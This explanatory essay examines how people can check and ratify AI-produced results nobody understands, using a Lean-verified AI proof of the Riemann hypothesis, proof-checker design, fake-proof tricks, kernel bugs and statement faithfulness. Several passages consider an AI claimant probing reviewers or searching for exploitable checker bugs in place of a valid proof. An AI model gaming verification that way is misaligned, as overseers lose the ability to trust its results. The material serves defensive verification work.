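# Reviewing and governing AI findings that no human can follow

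## What it means for a claim to be beyond human comprehension

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how closely the count of prime numbers follows a smooth formula. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude. It came without a readable paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that checks proofs written as code by people or AI systems. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its main library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof". Nobody understood it yet. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't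 even know why the theorem is true".

AI systems now produce results that no person has followed from start to finish, and people who have to act on these results need to know whether they can meaningfully check, accept or refuse them. Comprehension here means grasping why a claim is true, as opposed to having good reason to believe it. People can fail to comprehend a claim for several reasons. The reason determines what would help, which might be more time, a teacher, a new idea or, in the worst case, nothing.

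### Why people cannot follow a claim

The simplest obstacle is length. A proof is surveyable if a competent person can read it and check each step, and some proofs are far too long for that. One example is the proof that, however one colours the positive whole numbers red or blue, some three numbers with a² + b² = c² will share a colour. According to *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025), the computer search that settled this in 2016 left a record of roughly 200 terabytes, which takes a computing cluster about two days to check. The program ruled out cases, and a person who knows a little logic could follow any single step. But Yu and Jia put a generous human reading pace at about a thousand steps an hour, so a proof of a billion steps would take a million hours, or about five centuries of forty-hour weeks.

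The length of a proof often depends more on how it is written than on what it proves. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to give an almost complete proof that no general formula of the familiar kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages in 1824. The Riemann proof shrank much faster. Alpöge first spoke of a written version of more than 250,000 pages, then called the number a joke; *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as 60,000. A reader who spent ten seconds on each line of the Lean code would need about 24 working years. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition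 of 300,000. The theorems are word for word the same, and at the same pace the shorter version would take a little over five working weeks to read.

Yu and Jia worried that AI systems could plausibly produce proofs that nobody can compress much. Logicians have shown that some true statements have no short proof within a given formal system. The Riemann proof, at least in its first form, could be compressed, and lost more than 99% of its length in five days. But a proof can be surveyable without being understood. Somebody who spent the five weeks reading Lean code might confirm every step and still have no idea how the argument works.

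Expertise is a more familiar barrier. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a human-readable proof that a smooth flow of an idealised, frictionless fluid can break down in finite time. Specialists in fluid equations can read it, but nearly everyone else would need years of training first. The Riemann proof was the least digested. From a very early look, Tao thought it seemed to use the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of theory that connects number theory with other parts of mathematics. Few people have mastered all of that. Even Alpöge, who steered the work, has admitted to little mastery of one of the areas involved.

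Other claims rest on a pattern spread over thousands of variables, with no known short summary, though one may exist. In 2018 researchers at Google reported a neural network that could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had not known to be possible. The researchers could inspect every number inside the network, but they had no rule to give a doctor. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person who does not, or cannot, know the steps that matter to its result. A trained neural network is usually opaque in this sense because nobody can say what procedure its numbers jointly carry out, even though the steps of its training are known and students code them as coursework. The 200-terabyte search is hard to follow because of its length, but any step of it makes sense on its own, whereas a reader generally learns nothing from a single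 number in the network.

Sometimes people cannot understand a claim because they lack a concept it requires. Mathematicians got right answers from Newton's calculus for more than a century before anyone gave it a rigorous footing in the modern definition of a limit. In 1700, patience and a good teacher would not have been enough to provide that footing, because no one had thought of the definition yet. It is unclear how far the Riemann proof has this problem. Its Lean code draws on enough published mathematics for Rubinstein to have compiled a census of the results used, which suggests that the proof's length and the expertise it requires are the larger obstacles. Even so, understanding its new ideas may require concepts that have yet to be developed.

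The most radical possibility is that human minds could never grasp the claim. In the 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. A monkey, for example, cannot form the concept of an electron, however much we train it. McGinn saw no reason to think humans are free of such limits, and proposed that we are unable to understand the link between brain and consciousness. Yu and Jia raise the possibility that some provable mathematical theorems might likewise stay inaccessible to humanity as a whole.

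Critics reply that the monkey is a poor model. Daniel Dennett pointed out that a monkey fails to understand even the question about electrons, while humans can pose the questions that supposedly defeat them. Humans also think with the help of notation, instruments and colleagues, which let physicists reason about a particle in a superposition of two places even though nobody can picture one. A defender of McGinn can answer that such tools may deliver correct results that nobody grasps, as with the Riemann proof in its first week. The objection therefore leaves closure possible but makes any particular case very hard to establish, because humans can't distinguish a result they could never understand from one that awaits a new concept. McGinn's own example, consciousness, is a conjecture.

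Reasoning that is kept secret is different from reasoning that no human can follow. Courts in Wisconsin have consulted COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker kept the weighting of the factors as a trade secret, so defendants could not examine the reasoning. The remedy for secrecy is disclosure, and the obstacles are legal and commercial. Outsiders can easily confuse the two situations, and an organisation that wants to avoid questions has a motive to claim that its reasoning is too complex to explain.

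### Understanding, knowing, checking, ratifying

Someone who understands why a claim is true can explain the reasons and adapt them to a neighbouring problem. Knowing that it is true requires only good grounds for believing it, which may be another person's word. Checking a claim means following a procedure whose result bears on whether it is true. A claim is ratified when a person or body with authority decides that others may accept it or act on it. People regularly do one of these things without the others. McBurnett, for example, downloaded the formal proofs from OpenAI's bulk release of mathematical papers and checked them by machine, "not that I understood any of them".

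A proof can also be written for people to follow but not yet checked. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a rival 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the draft, which they had found with the help of AI models. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) objected that Vakil's post implicitly lent the draft the society president's imprimatur, but did not object to Masullo's publishing it. Readers thus had something close to an official endorsement of the draft before it had been checked. Alpöge's code, by contrast, passed its check even though almost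 nobody could read it.

Views differ on whether a proof should be understood before it is accepted. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis, said the announcement had "enormous historic significance" but announced no award. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the road to "rigorous human understanding" as arduous, and ties the prize rules both to correctness and to "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". On this view, understanding comes before ratification. According to Torres's summary, Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* expected that working mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it if the code held up.

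De Toffoli and Duede take a stricter position in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something people can share, find intelligible, and gain insight from. By that standard, 17 million lines of Lean are not a proof. One can accept their definition and still believe, because of the machine checks, that the hypothesis is true. Their definition concerns what mathematics is for, and Persiflage, who was delighted by Alpöge's result, also tells students that understanding is the goal.

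### Relying on what others know

People cannot check most of what they know for themselves. The philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence* is the standard account of this condition. A person is epistemically dependent when their reasons for a belief rest on what others know and the person cannot check. A patient who believes a diagnosis, for example, usually has no evidence about the disease but does have evidence about the doctor, and so has good reason to think that the doctor has good reasons. Hardwig argued that such a belief can be rational, and is often more rational than one the patient works out alone from a poor grasp of medicine.

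Hardwig's best-known example applies the point to science itself. A physics paper reporting measurements on short-lived particles had about a hundred authors. Some had built equipment, and others had collected data or analysed a share of it. No single author had the skills or the time to do the whole experiment, and many could not have said how a given number in the paper was produced. Either each physicist knew the result without possessing most of the evidence, or the team knew it and no member did. Hardwig found both answers hard to reconcile with the traditional picture of a knower as someone who possesses the evidence, but the alternative was to say that nobody knew the result.

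The physics team had the advantage that a doubter could ask whoever had done each piece of the work. Tao took some comfort in the Riemann proof also having a human author to talk to, but what Alpöge has said about the parts in which Claude was the expert limits that comfort. The explanations are also partly machine-made. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working guide to the proof with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, and used Claude Code to run an independent check of the Lean code. The guide is a draft that traces the hypothesis back to thirteen simpler-looking assumptions stated in classical terms, and it does not prove any of them outright. For parts of the argument, then, there may not yet be a person who understands the reasons that others are relying on.

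Verification by proxy means relying on a check that another person, institution or machine has carried out, instead of following the reasoning oneself. Hardwig's argument supports such reliance in general, but it does not establish which proxies deserve it.

### How much a check tells

A check is informative to the degree that it would have come out differently had the claim been false. One can put a number on this by dividing how often the check passes true claims by how often it passes false ones. The result is the likelihood ratio of the check:

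likelihood ratio = P(pass | true) ÷ P(pass | false)

To update a belief after a pass, multiply the odds beforehand by this ratio.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a check passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The ratio of those pass rates is 9, so a pass moves the odds from 1:1 to 9:1 and raises belief in the claim from 50% to 90%. Out of 100 true and 100 false claims, 90 true ones and 10 false ones pass, so 90 of the 100 that pass are true. If the check instead passes 90% of both, the ratio is 1 and half of the 180 claims that pass are true, so belief stays at 50%. Somebody who knew only that a check passes 90% of true claims could not tell which of these two checks it was.

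Confidence after a check also depends on the starting odds. If only one claim in a hundred of some type is true, passing the better check raises confidence in the claim from 1% to about 8%, so it is still probably false. A second check with the same ratio would raise confidence in the even-odds claim from 90% to nearly 99%, but only if the two checks make independent errors. If two reviewers trust the same faulty source, the second review may add no evidence to the first.

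A reader's sense of having understood an explanation is also a check, and the same measure applies to it. If a system can explain a false claim as fluently and persuasively as a true one, the ratio for this check is close to 1. A check's ratio can also vary with the claimant. Reviewers who catch 90% of honest errors may catch far fewer when the claimant, human or machine, has had many tries at getting past them, because each failed attempt shows the claimant something about what the reviewers notice. Estimating the ratio therefore requires claims whose truth is known in advance, including false ones from a source that was trying to get them through.

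## How a proof checker certifies a proof nobody has read

A proof checker that works as designed never passes a proof of a false statement. The denominator of its likelihood ratio is then zero, which is the best a check can have, and one pass is enough to establish the theorem. But real checkers are programs, and programs have bugs, so the strength of the evidence from a pass on the Riemann proof depends on how a false statement could have got past the programs that checked it, and how likely that is.

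### From a statement to a list of axioms

A Lean file contains definitions, which fix the meaning of the terms, along with formal statements and their proofs. These two lines state and prove a small fact of logic:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the formal statement that, for any two propositions p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" also holds. The second line is the proof. It uses the rule And.intro, which comes with Lean's definition of "and" (written ∧). Given a proof of A and a proof of B, in that order, the rule produces a proof of A ∧ B.

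Lean treats every proposition as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof of the proposition as an item of that type. The kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, works out the type of each piece of the second line. Since h has type p ∧ q, its right half has type q and its left half has type p. And.intro takes the proof of q, then the proof of p, and returns an item of type q ∧ p. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the two halves were swapped, the result would have type p ∧ q and the check would fail. The check doesn't depend on what p and q are about. The Riemann proof has vastly more steps, but the kernel checks them the same way.

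People rarely write long proofs in this explicit form. They type commands called tactics, which mean things like "simplify" or "argue by induction". A large component of Lean, the elaborator, expands these into a proof term, the complete argument in the style of the second line above. The kernel checks the proof term regardless of how it was produced.

The command `#print axioms swap` makes Lean list the axioms (unproved assumptions) that the theorem depends on, including those used by any earlier theorem it cites. This theorem depends on none. Ordinary mathematics uses up to three, which the Lean reference manual describes as standard and benign. The axiom `propext` treats two propositions that imply each other as equal. `Quot.sound` lets us identify related objects, as we do when we count 1/2 and 2/4 as the same number. `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick an element from any collection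 known to be non-empty, without specifying which. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. For example, `sorryAx` appears when someone has left a gap using `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

The list of axioms a theorem depends on can change with its proof. *The Footprint Moved*, an audit by the website Artificial Wasteland of its own Lean files, includes a one-line theorem about even numbers that depends on two axioms in Lean 4.35 and on all three of Lean's standard axioms in Lean 4.36, although nobody had edited the file. The theorem's meaning did not change, but the newer release proves a minor library fact differently, using the third axiom, Classical.choice.

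### Why a small program can carry the trust

A proof term is a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer much easier to check than to find. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare it with certificates in cryptography, where one party produces a certificate and another, with no reason to trust the first, checks it. In Lean, a person, a tactic or an AI system may search for the proof, and the search may be careless or even dishonest. The elaborator may also have bugs. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the elaborator and tactics do not affect soundness, the property of accepting only valid proofs, because the kernel should reject a bad proof term. Experts can therefore concentrate on the kernel, a fairly small program, instead of 17 million lines, and what they learn about it applies to every proof it checks.

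Lean can also export a proof term to a file, which other people can check on another machine with a kernel written by somebody else in another programming language. A mistake in Lean's own kernel then lets a false theorem through only if the other kernel also wrongly accepts the same proof. Chris Bailey wrote one such kernel, nanoda, in Rust. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is written in Lean itself and follows the official kernel closely. *Lean4Lean* (2024), the paper on it, lists three defences against mistakes in a proof assistant: testing, independent reimplementation, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should.

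### The checks on the Riemann proof

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard explained how to interpret "checked in Lean" when an AI system has written the code. In his Xena Project post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he poses four questions. One is whether the formal statement matches the claim, which human readers have to judge. Another is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can turn all of it into proof terms that its kernel accepts. The other two, as Artificial Wasteland paraphrases them, are whether the proof uses only the stated axioms and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof.

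Compiling a proof of this size is hard work. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated area of his computer, in case it did any damage. The computer quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which it did. Even a clean build means little if the build leaves out the file with the main theorem, a possibility covered by the checklist in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*

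A four-page note accompanied Alpöge's code, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recounts. The code filled 175,187 files. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, checked it the same day with the help of Claude Code and posted the results as they came in. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the following:

| Check | Result on 20 November | Time and machine | What a pass rules out |
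|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation with Lean 4.33.1 | All 175,187 files, no errors | Finished at 16:43 UTC | Unfinished proofs; honest mistakes by authors and tactics |
| List of axioms | Only the three standard ones, for all five main theorems | Not given | Added axioms; gaps in earlier files |
| Replay of the compiled files through Lean's kernel | All files accepted | Finished about 18:17 UTC | Theorems that entered Lean's records without passing the kernel |
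| nanoda | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | Bugs in Lean's kernel that nanoda does not share |
| con-leche, a formally verified kernel | All 1,468,418 declarations accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads, about 50 GB of memory | Programming mistakes in the checking method; flaws in the logic, if set theory is consistent |
| lean4lean | All files accepted | Finished about 21:55 UTC | Bugs in Lean's kernel that lean4lean did not copy |

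The replay guards against a program in the source code that adds a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. It doesn't guard against a bug in the kernel itself, which would let a false proof through both compilation and replay because they use the same kernel. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build matched the official copies byte for byte, so the library had not been altered.

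Computations in five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on steps, and the files passed after Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 gave no verdict on the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. The result in the table comes from a newer version of con-leche that did. Sutherland published the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes once unpacked, so that others could repeat the checks without compiling anything. They still need about 100 gigabytes of memory for the full procedure or 50 for con-leche alone, which is more than an ordinary laptop has.

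At 22:05 UTC that evening, Lean's official kernel was still checking the exported file, because it can use only one thread. By the following afternoon it had finished, and the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file, and two separate tools had matched Alpöge's theorem with the statement in Mathlib. Con-ron and several third-party checkers had also accepted the proof.

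### Added axioms and hostile code

The bluntest way to fake a proof is to declare the conclusion an axiom. Sonny's blog post *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates this and other tricks in seven tiny files, all of which compile without errors. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The axiom list exposes the two files that rely on an added axiom or a placeholder. Another file makes Lean skip the kernel, and only a replay catches it. Three files tamper with definitions or types, and they pass every automated check because the kernel correctly confirms a statement whose meaning is not what it seems.

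The axiom list can also be wrong, because Lean produces it after loading the author's code. In September 2023, participants in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023) discussed a file that proved False, a proposition that should have no proof, while the list showed no axioms. Lean is a general programming language, and code in a Lean file can run while the file compiles. It can delete files, as Buzzard feared, or interfere with the program that checks it. The reference manual therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and, as a precaution, treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

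For such cases the manual recommends a tool called comparator. It compiles the suspect code in a sandbox, exports the proof terms, and checks them outside the sandbox against a statement that a trusted person has written separately. The exported file contains data for a kernel to read and no program to run.

In September 2026, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits showed why this separation matters. They found a bug in how Lean extracts parts of text strings, and used it to make Lean 4.33.1 display a few nonsensical lines as a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) stresses that the kernel was not at fault. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with the same version of Lean, so compilation alone would not have ruled out such a trick. Nanoda's verdict does not depend on that bug, because nanoda is a separate Rust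 program that reads the inert file.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

If the kernel has a bug, a false theorem can have a clean list of axioms and pass any number of replays. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's file had no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, from which any statement follows. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

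Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, traced the error to the kernel's handling of what Lean calls nested inductive types (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). An inductive type defines a kind of data by listing the ways to build it. It is nested if it occurs inside another type in its own definition, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one and checks the translation. If the definition contained a parameter that none of its components used, the translation dropped that parameter, and the kernel never checked what the author had put there. A nonsensical expression in that place was enough to derive False.

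The elaborator would have caught the bad definition, but Kumar's file used a program to send it straight to the kernel. Some people suggested banning such programs. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. In his view, the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

Independent checking should have exposed the error, and the current version of nanoda did not share it. But Kumar's file also passed a version of nanoda that was one week out of date. An unrelated bug made that version wrongly accept the expression that Lean's kernel never checked. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before the report on Lean's kernel. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official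 kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, an attacker could exploit the bug even with Comparator.

A second kernel gives full additional assurance only if its errors are independent of the first's. The bugs in Lean and nanoda were unrelated, yet both wrongly accepted a file that exploited the two bugs together. A second check is much less useful when the claimant can search for such a file.

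In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing proof terms for a second check to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. He favours an older design, in which the programming language ensures that only the kernel's rules can create a theorem, so nobody needs to store the proof.

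Two days later de Moura's postmortem gave some evidence on the other side. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel. He found several, and nanoda caught all of them. Because he was deliberately searching for mistakes, this is not quite the case Paulson had in mind, but it suggests that a second kernel can stop bad proofs that the first lets through. However, the Lean release notes describe another kernel bug whose bogus proof nanoda also accepted. The stronger argument for stored proofs may be the one about hostile code. A stored proof term can be checked on a clean machine, whereas a theorem that exists only in the memory of a running program is only as trustworthy as everything else that has run there.

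A false Riemann proof would have had to exploit flaws in the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche at once, months after the summer's bugs had prompted many people to look for more. A model might in theory search for such a combination instead of a valid proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and led the development of con-leche, had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, attributes the apparent exceptions to publicity stunts.

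### Whether the logic itself is sound

All these kernels implement the same logic. If its rules allowed a contradiction, every kernel could be free of programming mistakes and still pass a false theorem. Work by Benjamin Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's logic, a form of type theory, is equiconsistent with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. This means that if either system is free of contradictions, so is the other. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Set theorists have worked with them for decades without finding a contradiction.

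*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves a tighter connection. The theorem covers formulas in second-order arithmetic, a language for talking about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Lean's logic can prove such a formula exactly when ZFC with those extra cardinals can. The Riemann hypothesis has well-known equivalents in this language, so anyone who accepts this form of set theory has no separate reason to doubt Lean's logic on the hypothesis.

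Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and then led the project to formalise his proof, which took about 20 work-years. He values mathematics for its consistency and "unparalleled reliability". In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) begins his discussion of Lean's reliability with its foundations. He writes that mathematicians who grew up with set theory can take "some reassurance" from a 1997 paper in which Werner showed how to translate between set theory and type theory in both directions. Hales adds that the translation from type theory into set theory covers a particular dialect of type theory and needs inaccessible cardinals.

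A theorem about a logic on paper may not cover the version of that logic that a program implements. The *Lean4Lean* paper notes that newer features of Lean, including nested inductive types, changed the theory enough that an earlier soundness proof no longer directly applied. The July bug was in the code for nested inductive types. Breitner thought the theoretical concerns about these types were overblown, because the theory had always seemed plausible to him and the complicated part was the bookkeeping in the code. He still set out to get a proof.

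### A checker with a proof of its own

A formally verified checker has a mathematical proof that it will never accept a false theorem. Breitner's first attempt, which he began on 30 July, was a program that would justify each of its steps in set theory. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. Con-leche instead has one general proof, made in advance, that covers everything it will ever accept. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

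The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, the model assigns a set to every type and an element of that set to every item of the type. Since proofs are items, a proof of a proposition becomes an element of the proposition's set. False becomes the empty set, so if con-leche ever accepted a proof of False, that proof would become an element of a set with no elements, which is impossible.

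The same argument covers both bugs in the checking code and flaws in the logic. If con-leche's code skipped a necessary check, or if one of its rules allowed a contradiction, the proof about con-leche could not be completed. De Moura similarly observed that finishing the verification of lean4lean, which was still under way in July, would have exposed the bug in nested types. The guarantee does not make checking slower. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib with 0.69 times as many machine instructions as the official kernel, and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

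The guarantee still depends on the set theory behind the model being consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out proving this without assuming something open to the same doubt. A contradiction in ZFC would also undermine the proofs in ordinary journals, so this assumption hardly counts against Lean in particular. Relying on the official kernel looks more awkward, because that kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But this circularity could have done harm in the Riemann case only if the official kernel had passed a faulty proof about con-leche and con-leche had also made a mistake on the Riemann proof.

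The proof about con-leche covers its source code, but the computer runs a compiled version, which depends on Lean's compiler and on supporting software such as the library for arithmetic on large numbers. To guard against errors in these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs, to prove that con-ron follows the same checking method. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that the same bug exists in both Lean's compiler or supporting software and Rust's, so a proof that passes both checkers has a high level of protection. The reference manual lists a few further assumptions, including that comparator works properly and that the trusted statement contains no human error.

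Scale is a more practical concern. The project to prove the generalised Courtade–Kumar theorem already exceeds 50 million lines of Lean, about three times the length of Alpöge's release, and some in the Lean community have proposed libraries of more than a billion lines. De Moura acknowledges that the current way of running external checkers will not cope with projects of this size. His team is working on more compact export files and on incremental checking, so that the independent kernels need not recheck the whole project after every change.

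## Checking that the formal statement says what was claimed

Every kernel that accepted the Riemann proof confirmed that the code proves the statement in its main file. Whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis is a matter for human readers. Kevin Buzzard made this the first of his four questions about Lean code, and his Xena Project post illustrates it with a definition along these lines, which looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

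```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. The statement above is false because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, because Lean requires only that a definition make sense. The name isn't evidence that the statement is correct either, and the Lean community warns in its checklist that anyone can write a complicated formula and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`.

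Buzzard's misstatement would do little harm, since a false statement has no valid proof and anybody who tried to find one would get stuck. A misstatement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example of each kind, using the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set (such as an interval with its endpoints) reaches a maximum. One Lean version omits "non-empty" and is false, because an empty set has no point where the function could reach a maximum. Another swaps two phrases, so that "there is a point x such that, for every y, f(y) ≤ f(x)" becomes "for every y there is a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)". The second statement holds for any function, since x can be y itself. A kernel would rightly accept a one-line proof of it, but the theorem about maxima would remain unproved.

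### The Riemann statement, clause by clause

Alpöge's main theorem uses Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, which Sutherland reproduces. The definition opens with `∀ (s : ℂ)`, meaning "for every complex number s", and ends with `s.re = 1 / 2`, meaning that s has real part ½. Three conditions in between restrict which values of s it covers.

The zeta function, ζ, takes a complex number s, which has a real and an imaginary part. Where the real part is above 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend the function from there to every other complex number except 1. The full definition of the Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of ζ has real part ½, leaving aside the negative even numbers and the point s = 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the last two conditions in turn and proves in Lean what happens. The first condition is easy to test by hand.

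| Condition | Meaning | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | s is a zero of ζ | The statement becomes false: s = 2 has real part 2 |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s is not −2, −4, −6, … | The statement becomes false: ζ(−2) = 0, and −2 does not have real part ½ |
| `s ≠ 1` | s is not 1 | Nothing changes |

The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are the "trivial" ones, which mathematicians set aside. The formula has n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. With plain n, the condition would also exclude s = 0, which would be harmless because ζ(0) = −½, not 0.

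The last condition is there because every function in Lean has a value everywhere, whereas ζ(s) grows without limit near 1 and has no value at 1. Lean sets 1/0 to 0, so Mathlib's ζ(1) comes out as (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.977, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who built this part of the library, explain in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis lacked the condition. He had not noticed the problem until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed it out. If the arbitrary value at 1 had been 0, the formal hypothesis without the condition would have been trivially false. Mathlib contains a proof that the value is not 0, so the condition turned out to be unnecessary.

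A reader also has to check for conditions that exclude too much. If someone added the requirement that the imaginary part of s lie between 0 and three trillion, the result would be a true statement that Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian already proved by computation in 2021. A valid proof of it would show nothing about zeros with larger imaginary parts. Mathlib's definition excludes only the negative even numbers and 1, none of which is a zero that the hypothesis concerns.

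Alpöge also proved the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that help to count primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …. Mathlib had no version of this statement, so the release supplies its own, which covers only s with real part strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland shows that "strictly" is necessary, because some of these functions have infinitely many zeros with real part exactly 0, and including those zeros would make the statement false. Sutherland notes that "GRH", the usual abbreviation for the generalised hypothesis, here refers only to Dirichlet L-functions. Number theorists also use the name for a broader conjecture, which the release does not prove.

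Checking the formal statement requires little reading. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, identifies two of the 175,187 files as "the whole claim", and Artificial Wasteland estimates that a person must read about two dozen lines, including the list of axioms. Nobody needs to read the other 17 million lines for this check. The Lean and Mathlib communities have vouched for the five theorems, and Rubinstein has also published his own explanation of why they have the intended meaning.

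Terms such as `riemannZeta` get their meaning from Mathlib. The file Sutherland used to check the five statements alone held 51,692 declarations, including the parts of Mathlib exported with them. Most people who read the two dozen lines will trust Mathlib's reviewers about the rest. The shorter version of the proof uses a later Mathlib in which some lower-level definitions differ, and Sutherland says he did not formally check that the two are equivalent.

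### Statements that take thousands of lines

The Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to state in Lean because Mathlib already had the zeta function. The Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, relates the shape of certain geometric spaces to the equations that define them. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean statement of it that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, not counting any proof, because Mathlib lacks several of the necessary definitions.

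The same problem arises with the classification of finite simple groups, for which the company Axiom recently announced a machine-checked proof in Lean. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem is that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The file containing the formal statement depends on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

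He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If an error had turned the definition of one sporadic group into that of a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the classification would be false and no valid proof could exist. The proof is therefore good evidence against errors that leave out a group. It is almost no evidence against an extra entry in the list or a definition loose enough to admit groups that do not belong, because these errors would weaken the theorem but leave it true.

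### Lean theorems that fall short of the paper

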